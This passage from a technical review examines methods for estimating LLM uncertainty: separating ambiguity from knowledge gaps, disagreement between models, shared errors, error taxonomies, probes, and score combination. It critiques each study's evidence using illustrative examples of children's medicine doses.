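To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known values of $p^*$, which they estimated by counting how often English Wikipedia links each answer to the question's subject. They used an entailment model to confirm that each passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a set of questions with several right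 answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that are often ambiguous.

They then measured how well each score ranked questions by the size of the model's gap, with a statistic that reads like AUROC. These are averages over six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters:

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
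| Probe on internal states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, several scores even pointed the wrong way.

A large gap in this sense need not mean a wrong answer. Wikipedia's counts for "one princess in Frozen" give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that puts 0.99 on Elsa and 0.01 on Anna has a gap of about 0.9 nats, even though both answers are correct. The near-chance figures therefore show only that the scores don't track distance from Wikipedia's frequencies. Goloburda and colleagues graded answers as right or wrong, which is closer to what an operator needs, and most scores kept much of their usefulness under that grading.

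### Comparing answers between readings and within them

If unclear wording and missing knowledge both end up in one number, the obvious remedy is to remove the unclear wording and see what changes. The method of Hou and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. A model writes several clarifications of the question $x$, each of which fixes one reading.
2. The model being tested answers several times under each clarification $C$, and the system groups the answers $Y$ by meaning.
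3. The system computes the entropy of all the answers pooled together and subtracts the average entropy within each reading. The difference is the variation between readings.

$$H(Y \mid x) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{between readings}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big]}_{\text{within readings}}$$

Take the parent who asks for a paracetamol dose without giving a weight. Suppose the clarifications are "for a child of 8 kilograms" and "for a child of 16 kilograms", with right ranges of 80 to 120 and 160 to 240 milligrams, and the model answers ten times under each. Four kinds of model would give these results, in nats:

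| Model's behaviour | Answers for 8 kg | Answers for 16 kg | Pooled | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule, one dose per weight | 100 mg ×10 | 200 mg ×10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Guesses between two doses | 100 mg ×5, 200 mg ×5 | 100 mg ×5, 200 mg ×5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Knows the rule, varies within the range | 80 mg ×5, 120 mg ×5 | 160 mg ×5, 200 mg ×5 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
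| Gives every child the same dose | 200 mg ×10 | 200 mg ×10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same pooled entropy, but splitting it separates uncertainty caused by an unclear question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. The first model needs the child's weight, which the question leaves out, while the second needs information from a reference book.

Every dose the third model gives is right, but its answers vary as much within each reading as the guesser's. Clarification separates input ambiguity from other sources of uncertainty, but it doesn't separate output variability from knowledge gaps. The variation within readings also includes randomness from the sampling procedure. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats that randomness as a separate component, alongside input ambiguity and knowledge gaps.

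The last model is the dangerous one. It scores zero on everything and overdoses the smaller child.

*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same structure to clinical databases. The system writes $N$ readings of a question, generates $M$ database queries for each, runs them all and compares the $N \times M$ results. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) reports that, of 664 database questions that leave the choice of reading open, 156 (23%) have a different answer under the other reading. On 79 questions that two of its authors checked, four models scored 25% against the benchmark's official answers and 57% when either reading counted as correct. Of the 236 answers that the benchmark marked wrong, 99 followed the other reading. Testing an uncertainty score on such a benchmark will count confidence in those 99 answers as a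 failure of the score.

### How well the methods find unclear questions

Sampling answers under every reading takes a lot of compute, and Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that it is often unnecessary. If each reading leads to its own answer, comparing the answers adds nothing to comparing the readings. If the model lacks knowledge, the answers can mislead, because the model may give the same answer under different readings, as in the last row of the table, or different answers to two wordings of the same reading.

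Their method therefore stops after the clarifications. A model writes them, merges those that mean the same thing, and estimates how plausible each remaining reading is. The score is the entropy of those plausibilities. On three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.633 for telling unclear questions from clear ones, compared with 0.609 for the method of Hou and colleagues. Most of the improvement came from questions about images and databases. On AmbigQA the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.670 and 0.667. The reduction in output is clearer than the gain in AUROC, since a database question took 196 output tokens instead of 5,073.

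An AUROC of 0.63 is poor in absolute terms. A system that relied on this uncertainty estimate to decide when to ask for clarification would annoy many users and still miss many unclear questions.

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, try to identify which phrase needs clarifying. Suppose a parent asks how many millilitres of syrup to give. The answer depends on the child's weight and on the strength of the syrup. Say that clarifying the weight alone removes 0.5 nats, clarifying the strength alone removes 0.2, and clarifying both removes 0.9. A Shapley value averages what each clarification contributes over every order of making them:

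$$\phi_{\text{weight}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.2) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_{\text{strength}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.3$$

The two add up to the full 0.9, and the system should ask about the weight first. The number of combinations to answer grows quickly, since five unclear phrases with two readings each give 32.

With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, this method had an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.607 for Hou and colleagues' method and 0.572 for semantic entropy. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote and grouped the answers, the older method scored slightly higher, 0.646 to 0.636. On AmbiEnt, a set of ambiguous sentences for testing logical inference, the newer method had a much larger advantage, 0.777 to 0.554. When a patient in a simulated medical interview described their phlegm as "pretty dark", the method flagged the phrase, and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm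 contained blood.

Liu and colleagues trained a probe on a model's internal state at the last token of the question, before the model writes any answer. On their medical questions, the probe distinguished vague versions from clear ones with an AUROC between 0.89 and almost 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy. The probe adds almost no delay, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

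Liu and colleagues' probe will probably perform worse in practice. GPT-4o wrote the vague questions by rewriting clear ones, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting style. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) raise this concern about a similar study in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their own classifiers, trained on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, where people wrote the questions. Liu and colleagues' probe scored 0.97 and 0.99 for the same model on two of their three sets.

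They also report that asking for clarification when the probe flagged a question raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average. But every question in that test was vague, and the simulated user always replied with the original clear version. A system that asked every time would have done at least as well, so the test doesn't show whether the probe avoids needless questions.

### Correcting an uncertainty score for ambiguity

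A weak ambiguity signal might still improve a score that predicts errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous, and used the estimate to adjust the predicted chance of error. For example, a model asked how many levels *Pac-Man* has may say 256 (the total) or 21 (the point after which the difficulty stops rising). A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong, and the adjustment lowered that to almost zero.

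For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the adjustment raised semantic entropy's PRR from 0.421 to 0.513. For a predictor that already combined six uncertainty scores, the best version of the adjustment raised PRR only from 0.555 to 0.571. On TriviaQA, PRR rose from 0.641 to 0.761 for semantic entropy and from 0.787 to 0.813 for the combined predictor.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the test with the true labels in place of the network's estimates, the true labels often helped less. For one score on TriviaQA, the estimates raised PRR from 0.204 to 0.569, but the true labels left it at about 0.20. The network's inputs include other uncertainty scores, so its output probably also reflects how hard a question is in general. The researchers also tuned their models on the same questions they used to report results for these two sets, which tends to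 inflate results. An operator may still benefit from the adjustment, but should not treat the network's output as a reliable sign that a question is unclear.

### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

All these tests assume that a question is either ambiguous or not. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that ambiguity also depends on the model. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two right answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but the question is ambiguous only for a model that has learned about both films. They call the full set of right answers world ambiguity, and the part available to a given model model ambiguity.

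To estimate the second, their method prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a clarified version of the question that would make that answer correct. The model then answers the clarified question several times from scratch, and the method keeps the original answer only if it appears often enough. If a model lists Holloway, writes "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" and reliably answers Holloway again, it probably has the knowledge to answer that reading of the question.

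The researchers tested four models, up to GPT-5.5, and found that larger models could reach more of the right answers. This fits Goloburda and colleagues' finding that having several right answers disrupted the strongest models' scores most. The new method recovered the reachable answers best in seven of twelve comparisons. When the researchers relabelled questions as ambiguous only if the model could reach at least two right answers, most earlier detection methods fell to near chance.

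The objection is a sound criticism of how researchers test these methods, but the decision rule that follows from it is risky in medicine. Under that rule, a model that can reach exactly one right answer should give it. A model that can give only the adult dose of paracetamol would therefore answer "How much can I take?" with that dose, even though the user may be twelve. The method also ignores interpretations of a question that a model can identify but not answer, which are a good reason to ask the user or call a pharmacist.

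This approach also misses self-consistent errors. A model that has learned a wrong dose will list it, write a clarification for it and give it again every time. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are hard to distinguish from knowledge when only the model's text is available.

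## Comparing answers from different models

Suppose a model answers 500 milligrams every time someone asks what dose to give a 15-kilogram child. If four other models give doses between 150 and 225 milligrams, the operator has good reason to doubt the first model's answer. Unlike a judge, the other models answer the question without being shown that answer.

The comparison works because a clear factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Models that have learned the fact agree on it, and those that haven't learned it usually give different answers. If two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they give the same wrong answer in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 99.4% of the time.

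Real errors overlap far more than this. If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.5, both are right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the rate that Kim and colleagues found on one benchmark, an answer both models agree on is right only 91% of the time.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families.

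### Turning disagreement into a score

The method of Hamidieh and colleagues needs only text. The model under test answers the question $n$ times, and each of $m$ other models also answers $n$ times. A function $s$ rates how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. If $r_k$ are the tested model's answers and $r_j^{(i)}$ are those of model $i$, the scores are

$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s\big(r_k, r_j^{(i)}\big)$$

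$$U_{\text{added}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$$

The paper calls variation in the model's own answers aleatoric uncertainty, its disagreement with other models total uncertainty, and the part of that disagreement that its own variation does not explain epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the model that keeps answering 500 milligrams has an average self-similarity of 0.95 and an average similarity of 0.40 to the other models' answers. Its own variation is 0.05, the total is 0.60 and the added term is 0.55. A second model with a self-similarity of 0.50 and the same cross-model similarity would also have a total of 0.60, but its own variation would be 0.50 and the added term 0.10.

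The total therefore equals the cross-model disagreement. An operator who only wants the total can skip comparing the model's own answers with each other, but the breakdown helps explain a high score.

In theory, the added term measures the distance between the model and an ideal one that answers with the true probabilities. Nobody has such a model, so the researchers use a group of ordinary ones instead and assume that their average is close to the truth. The method fails when the models in the group make the same mistake.

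### What the experiments found

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks. The total score used two answers from each of the five models, and the baseline used ten answers from the tested model, so both had a budget of ten. The table gives average AUROCs for six of the tasks, with the number of errors each model made on 100 questions:

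| Task | Own variation | Total | Errors per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 31–65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

The total did better on average on all ten tasks. The most convincing large gain is 0.15 on HotpotQA. The gains of 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation depend on a few errors per model. Another table in the paper also gives translation AUROCs below 0.4 for both scores, which can't be reconciled with the figures above.

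Larger commercial models also benefited. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although 0.58 is not much better than guessing.

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and took the 5% of answers with the lowest internal variation, which a consistency method would score as most reliable. Among these, the added term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is the most important result for self-consistent errors. The difference shrank among answers that varied more.

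Xue and colleagues proposed consulting a second model only when the first model's answers vary to an intermediate degree. This saves money, but it misses the errors the first model makes consistently, which are the ones a second model is most useful for catching.

Sampling more answers from the same model was a poor substitute for comparing answers from different models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, increasing the samples from five to twenty raised the average AUROC of a model's own variation from 0.74 to 0.77. Comparing one answer from each of the five models gave an AUROC of 0.89.

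Abstention improved less. The models answered about 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly. When the system withheld the most uncertain fifth of the answers, accuracy on the rest was 66.2% using own variation and 69.2% using the total. A perfect ranking would have reached 79%. On TruthfulQA, the total did slightly worse than own variation when the same share of answers was withheld.

### Having a second model read the answer

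Another method takes less compute because the second model doesn't write anything. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) feed the question and the first model's answer to a second model, then compute the answer's perplexity from the second model's token probabilities. If the first model gave the token "500" a probability of 0.97 and the second gives it 0.02, the token's perplexity is 1.03 under the first model and 50 under the second.

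On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The gain was largest when Qwen2.5-7B scored OLMo-7B's answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. Results on trivia questions were mixed. For answers that Llama-3-8B gave with a reference passage available, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen's perplexity.

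Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that AUROC is higher when the second model writes its own answer and the two answers are compared, but this takes 10 to 100 times as much compute per question. Their method doesn't need a second answer, but it does need token probabilities from the second model, so that model will usually be open-weight. The first model only has to return text.

### When disagreement is a false alarm

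Output variability raises this score too, because different models may give different right answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the added term worked best on tasks where the models tended to succeed on the same questions (this tendency had a correlation of 0.72 with the term's AUROC), and worst where they succeeded on different ones. Summarisation is the extreme case, since a text has many good summaries. An unclear question about a child can also raise the score if one model assumes a toddler and another a ten-year-old.

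Weak comparison models also cause false alarms, because their wrong answers conflict with a better model's right ones. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and using the total lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. The added term alone scored 0.35, so it tended to assign higher uncertainty to Llama's right answers than to its wrong ones. But weak comparison models can't be the whole explanation. The total also lowered Llama's AUROC on NQ-open, a set of real search questions, from 0.81 to 0.71, although two of the other models were clearly more accurate on that dataset.

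### When models make the same mistake

No comparison can expose an error that every model makes. Liu derives how often this should happen for $M$ models with average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$. If $s$ is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer, then all of them give it with probability

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

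The product is the chance that all $M$ models are wrong. For four models with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.0%, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. All four models give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions if $s$ is 0.5, and on 4.6% if $s$ is 0.9. Models can therefore fail on the same questions without much harm to the method if they give different wrong answers.

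Liu tested a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of questions, and their unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from a habit the models had in common, such as reporting a quantity in the default textbook unit.

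The science figure is doubtful because the panel's most common answer was right on 37% of GPQA questions, while Ding measured 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample from the same benchmark. Liu's test may have cut off or misread some answers. Still, Ding found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared confident errors on these questions.

How often models share a mistake seems to depend on the kind of mistake. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust and found that 55% of the non-existent module names were each invented by more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other fabrications. Several models can easily invent the same plausible name independently. Forecasting errors overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation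 of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable, but that applies to human forecasters as well.

### Whether a different developer is enough

In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the easiest way to get a suitable group of models is to take them from different companies. This is sensible, and such a group did work better than copies of one model with random noise added to its weights. But a group chosen this way is much less certain to be suitable than it seems.

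Kim and colleagues estimated how much various features of a pair of models contribute to shared errors. On the benchmark with the 60% rate, having the same developer raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Some products may have more in common than their makers disclose. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

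Models used as judges also share many errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The Qwen model's errors overlapped less with those of a Qwen model of a different size. These models judged claims or responses instead of answering questions, so the exact figures may not apply to question answering, but they show that an operator has to measure how much the models' errors overlap.

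### Choosing the models and settings

The best comparison model is accurate and makes different mistakes from the main model, but these aims often conflict. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading judges and those of small open ones, but the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the main model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A strong second model might repeat 50 of those errors and disagree with 40 right answers, so a pharmacist who checked every disagreement would review 90 answers and find 50 errors. A weaker one might repeat only 10 errors but disagree with 300 right answers, so the pharmacist would review 390 answers and find 90 errors. For children's doses, it may be worth reviewing 300 more answers to find 40 more errors.

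*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that choosing the most accurate models is the best strategy only if their errors are independent. It also finds that adding models eventually stops helping, because some questions are hard for all of them.

A small group of models is probably enough. With Mistral-7B as the tested model, Hamidieh and colleagues found that one comparison model already improved on using only the variation among Mistral's own answers, and that the largest further gain usually came from adding a second. One or two answers from each model gave most of the benefit. Liu asked two models first and called the other two only if the first pair disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 calls per question, but it accepts any wrong answer that the first two models agree on.

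The similarity measure should be chosen more carefully than it usually is. Hamidieh and colleagues mostly compared sentence embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers. When they used an entailment model on TriviaQA instead, the average AUROC of the total rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while that of own variation stayed at 0.77. Embeddings are risky for comparing doses, because "give 160 mg" and "give 500 mg" are nearly the same sentence. A program that extracts and compares the number and unit would be safer.

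Privacy may limit the choice of models more than accuracy does. A clinic that compares answers from four companies' models sends its patient's question to all four companies, and must check how each one stores the data and who can read it. A gateway that forwards requests adds another recipient. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) used the gateway OpenRouter to query 15 models. That is reasonable for benchmark questions, but using a gateway for a client's case would need much more scrutiny. Removing names helps, but a patient's age, weight and rare diagnosis may still identify them, and the models may need those details to answer.

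The clinic can avoid most of this by running the comparison models on its own hardware. Hamidieh and colleagues ran their five open models on two data-centre graphics cards, and Liu reproduced the main results with a panel of only open-weight models, though these were much larger. If the main model is commercial, only its supplier then receives the question.

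## Choosing methods that cover each other's gaps

Every method so far misses some errors, and running all of them on every question would be slow and expensive and would produce many false alarms. A second method is worth adding only if it catches errors that the first one misses. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to predict when that will happen by sorting wrong answers according to whether the answer changes from sample to sample and whether the model gave its tokens a high probability.

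| Type of error | Across samples | Tokens | Methods expected to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Varies | Probable | Consistency, judge |
| Entrenched | Stable | Probable | Judge from another developer |
| Confabulation | Varies | Improbable | Consistency, token probability, judge |
| Knotted | Stable | Improbable | Token probability, judge |

Two of these combinations can occur even though they may look contradictory. A model can repeat a wrong dose in every sample and still give each answer a low probability, because it spreads the probability over several wordings ("500 mg", "half a gram"). It can also change its answer between samples while most of the tokens have high probability, since a wrong name often contains only one improbable token.

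Suppose a system makes 100 errors: 50 are stable and probable, 10 stable and improbable, 10 variable and probable, and 30 variable and improbable. A consistency method can catch at most the 40 variable errors, and a token-probability method at most the 40 improbable ones. Because 30 errors are both variable and improbable, the two methods together can catch at most 50. Catching the other 50 requires a judge with better knowledge than the model. An operator who already measures consistency would therefore catch at most 10 more errors by adding token probabilities, but 25 more by adding a judge that recognises only half of the stable, probable errors.

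### How the classification did in tests

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure subjects), HaluEval (questions chosen to provoke made-up answers) and the unanswerable part of SelfAware. Each answer received 15 scores, six from consistency methods, five from token-probability methods and four from judges. The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each family:

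| Questions | Model | Consistency | Token probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| PopQA | Llama | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| PopQA | Gemini | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |
| HaluEval | Llama | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.704 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
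| HaluEval | Gemini | 0.571 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| Unanswerable | Llama | 0.587 | 0.502 | 0.578 |
| Unanswerable | GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |
| Unanswerable | Gemini | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

No family led in every case, and most of the leads were within the margin of error. Chauhan also picked the best score in each family after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance would probably do a little worse.

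On the unanswerable questions, every family of methods fell to near or below chance. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot. The model invents an answer, repeats it and gives it a high probability, and the judges lack the knowledge to reject it.

We can calculate how well a pair of methods performs from the paper's counts for Llama on TriviaQA. Llama made 205 errors. The consistency score and P(True) both flagged 119 of them, consistency alone flagged 23, P(True) alone flagged 28, and neither flagged 35. Reviewing every answer flagged by either score would therefore catch 170 errors, compared with 142 using only the consistency score, but it would also send 93 correct answers for review instead of 58. Both scores missed only 17% of this model's errors, but the model is small and old,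 and Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a greater share of their errors.

### Problems with the evidence

The results on unanswerable questions support a narrower conclusion than a "universal blind spot". An answer to one of these questions counted as right if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer". Only 36 of Llama's 500 answers did, along with 47 of GPT-4o's and 60 of Gemini's. The AUROC therefore measures whether uncertainty scores are lower for admissions of ignorance than for invented answers. An operator rarely needs a score for this, because a simple program can recognise "I don't know". It would be more useful to know whether invented answers get higher uncertainty scores than right answers to ordinary questions, which would take a test that mixes unanswerable and ordinary questions.

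The claim that most of these inventions were stable and probable is weaker still. Chauhan puts the share at 72% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini. For both models, the best consistency score was exact match, the share of samples identical to the answer. It was zero for every answer and ranked first only because the other consistency scores had even lower AUROCs. A constant score can't divide answers into two groups, and the thresholding rule classed them all as stable, even though none matched another sample.

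The share of answers in each cell also depends on the thresholds. Chauhan set each threshold to maximise the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. Setting the thresholds on one part of the data and applying them to another changed the cell shares by up to 12 percentage points, although the largest cell stayed the same in 11 of 12 comparisons. Another common rule maximises the F1 score, which balances catching errors against avoiding false alarms. This rule flagged every answer on HaluEval and the unanswerable questions, putting them all in the variable, improbable cell.

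Chauhan checked the cells against outside labels, such as how popular a subject is, and found that questions about popular subjects mostly had stable, probable answers. But this check included right answers as well as wrong ones. Models tend to be right about popular subjects, and right answers are usually stable and probable, so the result is weak evidence about errors.

Some of the remaining evidence is true by definition. Consistency and token-probability scores define the cells, so they can disagree only about errors in the drift and knotted cells, as Chauhan acknowledges. Disagreements with the judge are a real test, and they don't fit the prediction that a judge can detect all four types of error. On PopQA, the judge and the consistency score disagreed about 52% of GPT-4o's errors, and 70% of those disagreements were in the variable, improbable cell. Consistency flags every error in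 that cell by definition, so the judge must have accepted them. These errors make up more than a third of GPT-4o's errors on PopQA, and token probability flagged them too, but Chauhan reads the same figures as a success for the judge.

The token-probability column's label is also misleading in seven of the twelve rows. The column's best score in those rows came from P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, so they compare consistency with two kinds of judge.

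Finally, the study leaves out cross-model disagreement, since the other models only judged answers and never gave their own. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement with other models was higher for wrong answers even among the most stable answers, so it can help catch stable, high-probability errors, as a judge can. The classification is still useful for seeing which methods overlap, but operators have to count the errors in each cell for their own system.

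### What a model's hidden states add

A model's internal states might contain a signal that its output does not. Chauhan trained a probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B to recognise right answers on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.72 on new TriviaQA questions but 0.44 on the unanswerable ones. That test used a compressed version of the model, so Chauhan repeated it at full precision on four of the 32 layers. The AUROC on unanswerable questions was 0.63 at layer 8, 0.47 at layer 16, 0.61 at layer 24 and 0.43 at layer 32. After correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 remained distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. This signal is weak and rests on only 36 "right" answers.

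Probes can look far better than this. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.952 for a simple linear probe on three models of about 7 billion parameters, in a controlled setting with paired examples. Almost all of the signal lay along a single direction in the hidden states.

One explanation for the gap is that hidden states mostly show whether the model is recalling something, which is different from whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The association produces a right answer about where he studied and a wrong one about where he was born. They separated errors that relied on such associations from errors that did not, by blocking the model's attention to the subject and measuring how much its predictions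 changed. These are their AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B:

| Signal | LLaMA, association errors | LLaMA, other errors | Mistral, association errors | Mistral, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Consistency methods also did poorly on the association errors. This is partly to be expected, because Cheang and colleagues defined these as errors that depended on the subject at least as strongly as the average right answer did. But the result is good evidence that token probabilities, agreement and probes can fail on the same errors. Association errors were also concentrated among the most popular subjects, which people ask about most. On those subjects, LLaMA was right 52% of the time, and association errors made up 14% of its answers, or about three in ten of its errors.

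*Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes to detect unsupported claims from the hidden states of a second model that reads the answer, rather than those of the model that wrote it. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894, and a blended score reached 0.924. These figures fall to 0.859 and 0.901 when calculated for each task and then averaged, because some tasks have more errors than others. An operator can use this method with a commercial model, but needs an open second model and has to train a new probe whenever that second model changes.

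### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest combination is a weighted average. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert each score to a confidence $s_k$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

One way to combine scores from several methods is to choose the weights that give the best AUROC on a set of graded answers, then choose a threshold. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) provides free software for computing the individual scores.

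When two methods miss the same error, their scores can outweigh a third method that catches it if the system averages all three. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for agreement between samples, 0.2 for token probability and 0.3 for a judge. A model repeats the 500-milligram dose in every sample with a token probability of 0.97, and the judge rejects it. The combined confidence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.65 would give the parent the wrong dose.

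CoCoA, the method of Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, needs no labelled data. It multiplies the answer's token-based uncertainty by its average difference from $M$ other samples:

$$u = -\log p(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y, y_i)\big)$$

$g$ is the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1. The first factor is zero when the tokens are certain, and the second is zero when all the samples agree. If either factor is zero, the score is zero, whatever the value of the other. In the example with 100 errors, the score is high only for the 30 that are both variable and improbable, whereas either method alone could catch 40.

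The third option is to keep the signals separate and review an answer if any of them passes its own threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) suggests a version of this for high-risk uses, taking the larger of the two CoCoA factors instead of their product. This can catch 50 of the 100 errors, but the factors first need a common scale because the token-based one has no upper limit.

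Separate rules are also easier to explain to a reviewer, who can see which signal flagged the answer. However, their false alarms add up. If three independent signals each flag 5% of correct answers, together they flag 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each threshold has to be strict enough to flag only about 1.7% of correct answers, which lets more errors through.

### How much combining improves the ranking

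Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, CoCoA improved on the corresponding token-based score for every model and task. For Llama, applying CoCoA to sequence probability raised the PRR from 0.409 to 0.451 on question answering and from 0.399 to 0.519 on translation. They call multiplying the two factors a heuristic, but it did better than adding them. However, all three models were base models, and post-training greatly increases the number of confident errors, which CoCoA is least able to catch.

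Hobelsberger and colleagues work at the reinsurer Munich Re and at LMU Munich, among other places. They compared CoCoA with simpler methods on an instruction-tuned Llama model of 3 billion parameters, with 310 to 500 questions per set for most methods:

| Questions | Stated confidence (AUROC) | Agreement (AUROC) | Sequence probability (AUROC) | CoCoA (AUROC) | Sequence probability (ECE) | CoCoA (ECE) |
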